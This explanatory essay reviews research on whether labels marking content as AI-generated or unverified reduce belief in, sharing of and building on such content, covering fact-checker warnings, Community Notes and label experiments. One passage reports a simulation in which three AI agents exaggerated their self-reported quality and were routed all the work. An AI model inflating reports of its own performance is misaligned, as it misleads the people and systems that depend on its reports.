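# Do provenance labels stop the reuse of unverified AI output?

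## What labels on AI output say, and what they must do to prevent reuse

A label on AI output is a mark that gives people or programs information they could not easily get by looking at the item itself. AI systems produce text, images, mathematical proofs and data much faster than anyone can check them, and labelling the output is a common remedy. Meta, Google and TikTok have announced labels for AI-generated media (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025, *Labeling AI-generated media online*), and California and the European Union have written labelling duties into law. People who favour labels usually hope both to inform the public and to make readers, and the machines that increasingly read for them, slower to believe unchecked material, pass it on or build on it.

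On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The accompanying notes cautioned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors and that the state of checking varied from result to result, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. A label is supposed to limit this kind of damage, in which two papers rely on one unchecked manuscript. In this case, though, no reader had ignored the caution, since the dependent papers came out in the same release.

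### Origin and verification

A *provenance label*, such as "AI-generated", shows where an item came from. A *status label*, such as "unverified", "misleading" or "retracted", shows how far someone has checked an item, or whether it failed a check. *Unverified output* is machine output that no person or reliable checking program has confirmed. *Reuse* means making an item an input to something new by sharing, citing, copying or building on it.

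A provenance label shows where a text came from, and a status label shows whether it has been checked. People often treat the first as if it were the second, which can mislead them, as four cases show. An AI system writes a proof and a proof checker accepts it, which makes it a formal proof, defined by Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. An AI system summarises a long document and nobody compares the summary with the original. A journalist writes an article and a fact-checker goes through it line by line. A neighbour repeats a rumour. The label "AI-generated" applies to the proof and the summary, so a reader who treats it as a reason for caution will distrust the proof, which is probably the most reliable of the four, and accept the rumour. The label "unverified"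 would apply to the summary and the rumour, which do call for caution.

Technical records of origin do nothing to close this gap. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani, 2026) argues that a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can recognise, encodes only which model made the content, not whether the content is true. Signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to a file, has the same limit. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that credentials under C2PA, the main standard for such records, help people check provenance but do not establish accuracy. AI labels can tell people how an image was made but not why, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), so a hoax and an honest illustration get the same mark. David Rand, a management scientist at MIT, points out in an MIT Sloan article that much AI-generated content is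 not misleading and that people produce much of the content that is.

Status is harder to record than origin, partly because it changes. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) describes a registry that lists every issued version of an image and which version, if any, is current. When the issuer replaces or retires a version, its status changes even though the image stays the same. A maker can record origin in the file once, but readers have to look up the status and check it again later in case it has changed.

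A status label must also state what was checked, because "checked" alone is of little use. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that, of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with code for the proof checker Lean, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the code and assumed the whole paper was verified would have been wrong.

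It also matters who does the checking. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) extends a protocol that AI agents use to hand tasks to one another. The older version recorded who had produced a result but not whether anyone had checked it. The new one adds a field with five values, from unverified through self-, peer- and tool-verified to human-verified. A simulation in the same paper gives a reason to keep those values separate. Three of its ten agents exaggerated their own quality, and a router that picked the agent with the best self-reported score got an average output quality of 0.55. Picking at random got 0.68, and picking by true quality got 0.95. This outcome was close to certain because the three exaggerated scores were the highest in the pool, so those agents got all the work. Across 36 variations, trusting self-reports did worse than picking at random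 in only ten. The scores described agents, not single outputs, but a "verified" label on an output also seems much less reliable when the producer wrote it.

### Believing, sharing, citing and building on

People can reuse AI output without believing it. In their experiments on misleading AI-generated images, Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief and engagement separately, reasoning that people's choice to interact with a post depends only partly on how accurate they think it is. They may also find it funny or personally relevant. Every label the team tried lowered belief in the post's claims, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with the post.

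Citing an item or building on it depends even less on believing it. A scholar can cite a paper to attack it, or copy a reference from someone else's list without opening it. A programmer can paste in AI-written code because it runs, without considering whether it is right in every case. A program can load a dataset without anyone judging the data. So a drop in belief is weak evidence of a drop in citation, and weaker evidence that anyone will keep the item out of their own work. Building on an item is probably the most harmful of these acts, because the error then becomes part of something new, under another name and often without a label.

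Labels can also fail to weaken a message's effect on what people believe. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans.

### Five steps from a label to a changed decision

The argument that labels prevent reuse depends on five premises: someone attaches the label, the label survives copying, the next user notices it, the user understands it, and the user therefore leaves the item alone until somebody has checked it.

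Research on warnings and persuasion has used sequences like this for decades. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* sets out the communication-human information processing model, in which a warning travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver then has to notice the warning, stay focused on it, understand and remember it, reconcile it with existing beliefs, become motivated to comply, and act. Processing can stop at any of the receiver's stages, according to *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. The psychologist William McGuire split persuasion into twelve steps, each dependent on success at all the earlier ones. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* compares his scheme to a chain that cannot be stronger than its weakest link.

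That comparison is too generous. If each step lets through only a fraction of cases, the whole does worse than its worst step. Treat each step as a probability, conditional on success at the steps before it, and the chance that a label prevents a given act of reuse is the product:

P(prevented) = P(attached) × P(survives | attached) × P(noticed | survives) × P(understood | noticed) × P(acts differently | understood)

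The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier successes. The example below starts with 1,000 occasions on which someone would otherwise reuse an unverified item. Its probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Occasions still on track | Reuses prevented if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attaches the label | 0.9 | 900 | 72 |
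| The label survives copying | 0.5 | 450 | 130 |
| The user notices it | 0.6 | 270 | 108 |
| The user understands it | 0.8 | 216 | 81 |
| The user acts differently | 0.3 | 65 | 216 |

The product is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.065. Four of the five steps succeed at least half the time, but the label prevents only 65 reuses in 1,000. The last column shows where improvement would help most. With these numbers, a law that got every item labelled would raise the number of reuses prevented per 1,000 from 65 to 72, while a change that made every user who understood the label act on it would raise it to 216.

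Real values will differ by setting, and nobody seems to have measured all five on the same material. The first step concerns *coverage*, the share of items that should carry a label and do. The second concerns *label loss*, which happens when a label disappears or weakens as someone copies, converts, summarises or rewrites the content. Rijsbosch and colleagues, whose audit LeeYouk cites, provide a partial measurement. They uploaded material with standard AI-provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and only 61 percent of the uploads received a label. The European Commission's election guidelines, which *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) discusses, recommend that labelled content keep its label when others share it on the same platform, but this doesn't cover a screenshot posted elsewhere.

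Research on computer security suggests that readers may not notice provenance labels. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor describes an eye-tracking study in which most users did not try to look for the lock icon that browsers show on secure sites. Cranor adds that people pay less attention to an indicator the more often they see it, which is a drawback for a label meant to appear on much of what is published.

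Cranor's distinction between warnings and notices helps with the last two steps. A warning alerts people to a hazard that calls for immediate action, and a good one says specifically how to avoid it. A notice describes a characteristic of something and leaves the judgment to the reader. "AI-generated" is a notice, while "unverified" is closer to a warning. But "unverified" usually comes without instructions, so a reader may understand it and still not know whether to discard the item, use it with a caveat, or check it, and if so, how.

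The multiplication is a simplification. Cranor cautions that people may skip or repeat steps, and Rice and Atkin (2009), in *Public Communication Campaigns*, call McGuire's steps only "possibly sequential". A label can also prevent reuse without being understood. Someone who wrongly reads "AI-generated" as "false" may well not share the item, and that would count as a success in the tally even if the item was true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the worry that labels lead people to confuse the authenticity of an image with the truth of what accompanies it. The product also describes only one user on one occasion, and the next user starts with whatever label the previous one left in place.

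The middle steps are different for machines, because whether a program reads a label depends on its instructions rather than on how visible the label is. In Prakash's protocol, for example, agents that do not understand the verification field ignore it. Once a program reads the field, its designers can make the final step almost certain with a *block*, a rule that prevents the use of an item until someone has cleared its status.

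### Why the evidence comes from elsewhere

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), a review by MIT researchers, found little direct evidence on AI labels and drew on the large literature on fact-checkers' warnings instead. Later experiments have tested AI labels directly, but they mostly measure beliefs and stated intentions. To judge whether labels stop people from citing or building on AI output, we still have to rely on indirect evidence from three sources, some more relevant than others.

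Misinformation warnings are the closest match in form to labels on AI output, because they are short marks beside a post that ordinary users see in a hurry. Researchers can assign them at random, so the causal evidence is good. But a warning typically means that a fact-checker found a claim false. Wittenberg and colleagues caution that methods proven on such claims may or may not work for AI-generated content, particularly images, audio and video, which people tend to find especially credible.

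Retraction, a journal's notice that a published paper should no longer count as reliable, gives evidence on real reuse. Citations leave a public trail over many years, and the notice, like a label on AI output, has to reach copies already scattered across databases and hard drives. But a retraction means that an item failed a check, while "unverified" means only that nobody checked it, so the item may be perfectly sound. It makes sense to stop relying on a retracted paper, but an unverified one only needs checking first, which takes time. Skipping that check will often do no harm. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 percent, within a day. The true share with errors may be higher, but if most unverified items hold up, users will learn from experience that they can ignore the label. "Unverified" will therefore probably deter people less than "retracted" does. If scholars go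 on citing retracted papers, that is a bad sign for the milder label, but a strong response to retractions would prove little about it.

The third body of evidence comes from data systems. Some keep *data lineage*, a record of which items were made from which others and by what process, so that when a source turns out to be bad, an operator can find everything made from it. Of the three, only data lineage deals directly with building on an item, and it can handle items marked "unverified" as easily as those marked "failed". But it depends on every copy and transformation passing through software that keeps the record, which doesn't happen when someone pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into an email.

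## Whether readers believe and share labelled falsehoods less

### Fact-checkers' warnings

People who see a fact-checker's warning on a false headline tend to believe the headline less and are less willing to share it. Martel and Rand (2023) drew this conclusion in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, a review of existing research, and added that the size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content it is applied to. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, then pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Each participant judged 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false, and was randomly assigned to see either warnings on most of the false ones or no warnings. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent.

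Both figures are relative to the level without warnings. For example, if 40 people in 100 would share a false headline without a warning, about 30 would still share it with one.

Many Americans, especially Republicans, distrust fact-checkers, but warnings lowered belief by 12.9 percent and sharing by 16.7 percent even among the most distrustful participants. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy brief on the same experiments, lists five possible reasons. People may accept a verdict on one headline while doubting fact-checkers in general. They may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. Some people may profess distrust to show party loyalty. A warning may also prompt people to look again and spot the problem themselves, or make them worry about their reputation if they share something already marked as false.

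Worry about reputation would explain why distrust of fact-checkers weakened the labels' effect on belief more than their effect on sharing. An earlier analysis by Martel, in *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, also found that distrust weakened the effect on belief, but found no evidence that it weakened the effect on sharing. If reputation is part of the reason, labels will lose some of their benefit when nobody else can see what a person does, such as when someone pastes a doubtful AI-written paragraph into private notes.

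Intentions stated in a survey may not match behaviour. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), Meta reports that at least 53 percent of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a post decided not to when a warning told them that a fact-checker had found it untrue. The figure is Meta's own, relayed by a fact-checking organisation, and has no comparison group. Some of those users would have changed their minds anyway, so the warning's effect must be smaller than 53 percent.

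### Labels on AI-generated images

All of those warnings were status labels that gave a verdict. Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether a provenance label has the same effect, in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated and misleading. The team compared process labels, which describe how an image was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead.

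The first experiment, with 3,223 people and 14 posts, used four labels modelled on those of real platforms. They described the image as AI-generated, artificial, manipulated, or false, and the "false" label also referred to independent fact-checkers. In the second experiment, with 4,356 people and 29 posts, a label could say that the image was "edited or digitally altered", that it was "generated using artificial intelligence", or neither, and could also say that the image "could mislead people". In both experiments, a control group saw the posts without labels.

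Participants first said how likely they were to share, like or reply to the post, or to look for more information. They then did an unrelated task to distract them from the post, and afterwards rated how much they believed its main claims. Taken together, all the kinds of label lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The participants answered on five-point scales, so if the standard deviation were one point, a drop of 0.21 standard deviations would move the average from, say, 3.0 to about 2.8. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a label will believe the post less than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label did nothing. The label does reduce belief, but its effect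 is much smaller than the usual differences between people.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23, although the difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34, which was no more than would be expected from adding the separate effects of the two statements.

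Labels had smaller effects on what people said they would do. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, first for all labels together and then for the "AI-generated" label alone.

| Intention | Any label, October | Any label, December | "AI-generated" alone, October | "AI-generated" alone, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Like | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
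| Reply | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Look for more information | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

None of the figures in the last two columns differs reliably from zero, and neither do the figures for replying. Each of the other three labels did reduce sharing in the October experiment, which suggests that the wording made the difference. In December, the effects on engagement tended to be smaller, and many were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the "AI-generated" label's effect on sharing ran from −0.18 to 0.04, which includes the −0.11 for all labels together. The evidence that a provenance label discourages sharing less than a harm label therefore comes mostly from the October experiment.

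The team calls its effects modest and expects them to be smaller in real feeds. Each label was a small banner under a single post, and some participants said in their comments that they missed it at first. Participants also answered in 2023, when many people barely knew what generative AI was, and people may read the same label differently now.

### Labels on AI-written arguments

Gallegos and colleagues found even less effect when they labelled text that argued for a policy. In July 2024 they had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o about geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. They chose topics on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages could persuade. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about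 its author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. This shift differed by 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and readers who saw no label, with a confidence interval of roughly two points either way, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they would share it. Of the readers who saw the label, 94.6 percent said afterwards that an AI had written the message, so nearly all of them had noticed the label and believed it. The label therefore succeeded at the first four of the five steps but did not measurably change how people reacted to the message.

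A small penalty for AI authorship may still exist. Among participants who believed what they were told about the author, the penalty was 1.82 points relative to the human-expert label, just short of statistical significance. The team had planned its sample to detect a three-point difference, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 1.82 points. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

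Wittenberg's team saw belief fall and Gallegos's team did not, and one obvious difference is that the first group labelled images and the second labelled text. A realistic photograph is evidence that something happened, and learning that an AI system made it removes that evidence. An essay on drug imports never offered evidence of that kind. But AI labels can lower belief in text too, so the difference between images and text cannot be the whole explanation. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of British adults found an article less accurate when a label attributed it to AI, though the label had limited effects beyond that. It also cites earlier experiments in which AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy or quality of content and others in which they made no significant difference, and suggests that samples of volunteers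 may explain part of the disagreement.

A better one, I suspect many readers would guess, is the difference between a claim and an argument.

Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument whoever wrote it, but they have little except the source to help them judge a bare claim, such as a caption saying that a politician has been arrested. Gallegos and colleagues lean towards this view. Their messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and in their longer discussion they suggest that logical, fact-based writing is credible whatever its source.

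Studies of health messages support this only in part. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and strong arguments made up for only some of the loss. The same review describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues, however, cite conversational studies in which the label made no significant difference. Good arguments probably reduce the effect of an AI label without removing it.

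Two features of the Gallegos experiment may also have kept the label from making its messages less persuasive. The label credited an *expert* AI model trained in US policy, which could have offset any distrust. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages beforehand, so participants who disregarded the label were not making a mistake. The result shows that naming an AI author does little to weaken a sound argument, but not how the label would affect an unsound one, or how the word "unverified" would affect either. Still, an AI-written proof or consultant's report is more like these policy messages than like a fake photograph, so labelling it "AI-generated" will probably raise less doubt.

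### What people do on real platforms

The best evidence on actual sharing comes from X, formerly Twitter, where users write the warnings. Under its Community Notes system, anyone enrolled can propose a note on a misleading post, and X displays the note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them, about one in six.

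X does not assign notes at random, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. They compared each post that received a note with a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment the note appeared. Their estimate of the note's effect is the gap between the two after that moment. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and, as expected, found no effect during that hour.

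| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes appear late. An average post would have collected 2,234 reposts without a note, and the note prevented 259 of them. If the note prevented 46.1 percent of later reposts, only about 560 of the 2,234 were still to come when it appeared, and about three quarters had already happened. A label that nearly halves sharing after it appears can therefore have a small effect on total sharing. Consistent with this, Slaughter and colleagues found that notes prevented the most engagement when they appeared soon after the post.

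Reposts also fell much more steeply than views. By the figures in the table, reposts per new view dropped by a little under 40 percent, so people who saw the posts were less inclined to pass them on. In X's own randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues cite, notes made users 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost misinformation. Warnings reduced sharing intentions by a similar amount, 24.7 percent, in Martel and Rand's surveys, which is some reassurance that the surveys were not badly misleading.

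Reductions were larger for posts with images or video than for text-only posts, and larger where the note's writer raised concerns about altered media. This is encouraging for labels on AI-generated images, but someone who writes that a picture was doctored is accusing someone of wrongdoing, and the label "AI-generated" carries no such accusation.

Other studies of Community Notes disagree about the size of the effect. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one group of researchers first found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent on average, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since a study that counts only what happens after a note appears will find a much larger effect than one that also counts what happened before.

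Notes slow the spread of the posts they are attached to, but they do not seem to make the people who wrote those posts more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares 29,049 posts that received a visible note with 28,886 similar posts whose notes never appeared. Over the following four weeks, the users in both groups posted at practically the same rate.

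Evidence on AI labels in real feeds is much weaker. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. But creators had added nearly all the labels in its sample, and those who disclose their use of AI may make different videos from those who do not, which could hide a real effect of the label. Two 2026 studies cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) report lower engagement with AI-labelled content, but in a study cited in LeeYouk, a label did not significantly change the engagement that people reported.

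A randomised trial on a working platform would help settle the matter. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered one to run on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in spring 2026. They planned to publish answers of similar quality from identical-looking accounts and count clicks, likes, comments and saves. Some answers would have no label, some would be marked "AI-generated", and some would have a label that also mentioned human revision or supporting references. With 200 users in each group, the trial could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on perceived credibility, which is larger than the 0.14 that Wittenberg's team found for belief.

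### How long the doubt lasts

People still read labelled falsehoods, and reading a statement once makes it seem truer the next time, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust across ages from 5 to 80 and many kinds of content, including fake headlines. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people read trivia statements up to 27 times and judged their truth a week later. Belief increased with repetition, but the largest increase came when people saw a statement for the second time.

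Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed people actual fake-news headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate both later in the same session and after a week, even when a label had marked it as contested by fact-checkers.

Readers may also forget the warning sooner than the claim. Persuasion researchers call the result a sleeper effect. People first discount a message because of a sign that it is unreliable, but they later stop connecting the sign with the message, and the message regains its influence.

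*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) tested warnings on false political headlines. Participants rated 15 headlines, three of which the researchers had invented. A warning that the story was made up appeared before the false headline, underneath it, or after the participant had rated it. Two weeks later, 418 people rated headlines again without warnings. In the first session, people who saw a warning before or with a false headline believed it much less than people who had not yet been warned. By the second session, the groups' belief in the false headlines was similar, and people again favoured the false stories that suited their politics. At the end, they judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented headlines to be true, although the researchers had told everyone that all three were false.

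The experiment had no group that never received a warning, so it cannot show how much of the benefit survived. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, left some false headlines uncorrected for comparison. People saw each correction once, for a few seconds. The researchers retested 351 people after a week and another 369 after a month. Belief in the corrected headlines rose again over both periods but stayed below belief in the uncorrected ones.

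Belief in the false claim stayed low among participants who were sure they remembered the correction. Among those who remembered it at first and then forgot it, belief rose again, and after a month it was about where it had started. In an experiment in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, however, better memory did not reduce belief. Some participants took a memory test straight after reading a fact-checking article. A week later they remembered the article better than the others did, but they believed the false rumour just as much. It is therefore unclear whether making warnings more memorable would make them more effective. Perhaps remembering the details of a correction is different from remembering that there was one, or perhaps people who are inclined to reject a claim also pay more attention to its correction.

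Reminding people of the original cue may not restore their doubt either. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues on health headlines that opened with words such as "Shocking!". The opening made readers sceptical at first, but the scepticism wore off within two weeks to 54 days. In one experiment, it wore off even when the researchers reminded people of the sensational wording. The headlines were true and had no warning labels, so the results are only loosely comparable to those for labelled falsehoods.

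The fading of a label's effect matters less for sharing than for other kinds of reuse. People usually decide whether to repost something within moments of seeing it, while the label is still visible. Someone who cites a result or builds on it may do so months later, from memory or notes, when most of the effect measured in these experiments may have faded. Grady and colleagues observe that a platform could rely on people's first reaction to a label if it made sure they never saw the item again without its warning. Readers who move between a chatbot, an email and a document may see the item again without one.

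The format of a warning also affects how long its effect lasts. Wahlheim and colleagues compared corrections that repeated the false detail and marked it as false, gave only the true detail, or did both. Doing both kept belief in the false detail lowest after a week and after a month. Marking the detail as false worked well at first but lost more of its effect over a month than over a week. The earlier *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* (Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim, 2022) likewise found that people remembered the truth best when a reminder of the falsehood came just before it. This is a problem for the label "unverified", which cannot supply the true version because nobody has yet established it.

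## Why an AI-generated label is not a warning of error

Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. In ordinary use, the label "AI-generated" also goes on accurate summaries, correct proofs and illustrations that don't mislead, and the label does harm if it makes people believe those less.

### Discernment

*Discernment* is the gap between how much people believe sound items and how much they believe unsound ones:

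discernment = belief in sound items − belief in unsound items

A label improves discernment only if it lowers belief in unsound items more than in sound ones. The table compares two imaginary labels, using invented figures.

| | Readers who believe a sound item | Readers who believe an unsound item | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Label A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
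| Label B | 68% | 30% | 38 points |

The two labels would appear equally good in an experiment that used only unsound items, even though label A only makes readers more doubtful and doesn't help them tell sound items from unsound ones. Label A can also do more harm than good. If 90 of every 100 labelled items are sound, the average reader loses nine correct beliefs for each false belief the label prevents.

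### True headlines with an AI label

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) measured the effect of AI labels on true and false headlines in two online experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, in 2023, Americans saw 16 news stories shown as Facebook posts. Half of the stories were true. Each story had one headline by a person and one by ChatGPT, and each participant saw only one of them. A control group saw no labels. One group saw AI labels on all the ChatGPT headlines, another saw them on half of the ChatGPT headlines, and a third saw them on half of the ChatGPT headlines and half of the human ones. A fifth group saw the label "false" on every false headline. Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them, on six-point scales.

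When all the ChatGPT headlines had the label, their ratings fell by 0.17 points, about equally for true and false headlines, as with label A. Ratings of human headlines wrongly given the label also fell, by 0.12 to 0.20 points depending on the comparison, so the label itself caused the doubt. The label "false" lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the AI label.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, tested why people marked the headlines down. Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant that AI had polished a journalist's article, others that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no significant effect with either of the first two definitions. It lowered ratings by 0.08 points with the third, close to the 0.10-point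 drop when participants got no definition. People apparently assume that "AI-generated" means full automation without human supervision.

Readers therefore seem to take the label as a sign that nobody checked the item. That will often be wrong for established news organisations, which mostly use AI in more limited and supervised ways, according to Altay and Gilardi. It will be right when someone pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a report, but the label is the same in both cases. These experiments covered only headlines, and people were so reluctant to share any of them that a further drop in sharing would have been hard to detect.

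The British study in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, run in mid-2024, used a full article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC news page. About half of the 3,861 adults in the study saw a note at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

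Half of the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less in that group, which implies a drop of roughly 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. Some of the drop may therefore come from unfamiliarity with AI and fade as people get used to it. The study had no false version of the article, so it could not measure whether the note helped readers tell true from false.

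Part of the penalty may be unrelated to accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty, novelty and meaning when they thought AI had made them. A painting cannot contain a factual error the way an article can. The same review cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because people saw the work as less legitimate.

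### Science posts on Chinese social media

Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang, media researchers in Beijing, found a worse result than an equal fall in credibility for accurate and false posts. In spring 2024, they had 433 people in China rate the credibility of eight Weibo-style posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written the posts from articles that debunked rumours; half gave the correct science and half repeated the rumour. The researchers labelled a randomly chosen share of the posts as AI-generated, with a red notice at the top.

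The notice made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible, according to *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about the experiment. The researchers' regression estimates imply that credibility ratings fell by 0.21 points for correct posts and rose by 0.71 for false ones, on a five-point scale. People rated correct posts about 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, but rated the two about equally with it.

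Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual. They also suggest that readers think of machines as cold and poor at explaining, which hurts correct science. They add that public attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. Participants with negative views of AI marked correct posts down more, but on one of the two topics they also gave false posts a smaller boost.

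The study used only eight texts and one credibility question, and most of its participants were under 40 and had a degree. That is weak evidence for such a large reversal, and Altay and Gilardi found nothing similar in the United States or Britain. There is stronger evidence that labels reduce belief in true content. LeeYouk, for example, cites a study in which people became more sceptical of true claims when the claims were illustrated with labelled AI images.

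### News pictures and misremembered origins

A label can affect discernment only if readers notice and understand it. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in the small caption under a news picture. In the study, 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California, from the news site The Conversation. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched image made with the AI system DALL·E, and each picture appeared with or without a caption naming its source. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter, and afterwards had to answer yes or no to whether the picture was AI-generated.

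| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The AI label raised the share of correct answers for the AI image by only 5.8 percentage points. If readers who missed the label guessed the same way as readers who never had one, only about 11 percent learned the picture's origin from it. Participants spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page, so they had time to read the caption. The agency credit did little better, since more than four in ten people who saw it still mistook a real photograph for a fake. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, nearly all the readers who saw an AI label registered it.

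Neither the kind of picture nor the caption changed average demand for the newsletter, although the experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points. But people who *believed* that the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief reduced demand. This is plausible, but they did not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture only after the newsletter decision. People who disliked the article may have been more inclined to say its picture was AI-generated. When the researchers used the random assignment of labels to isolate the effect of belief, they found that belief lowered the outlet's perceived quality, but their estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether belief affected it.

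One participant thought the caption meant that AI had written the whole article. The label applied only to the picture, but it cast doubt on text that a human had written.

### The case for labelling origin anyway

People may want to know where something came from whether or not it is accurate. A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's American participants favoured labels on AI-generated content, and *Drowning in AI Slop* cites research in which social media users generally wanted all such content labelled. A buyer may want a painting by a person, and a reader may want to know whether a columnist wrote the column. Rating an accurate article lower because of its label is a mistake, but preferring a human painter is a matter of taste. A label lets people act on that preference.

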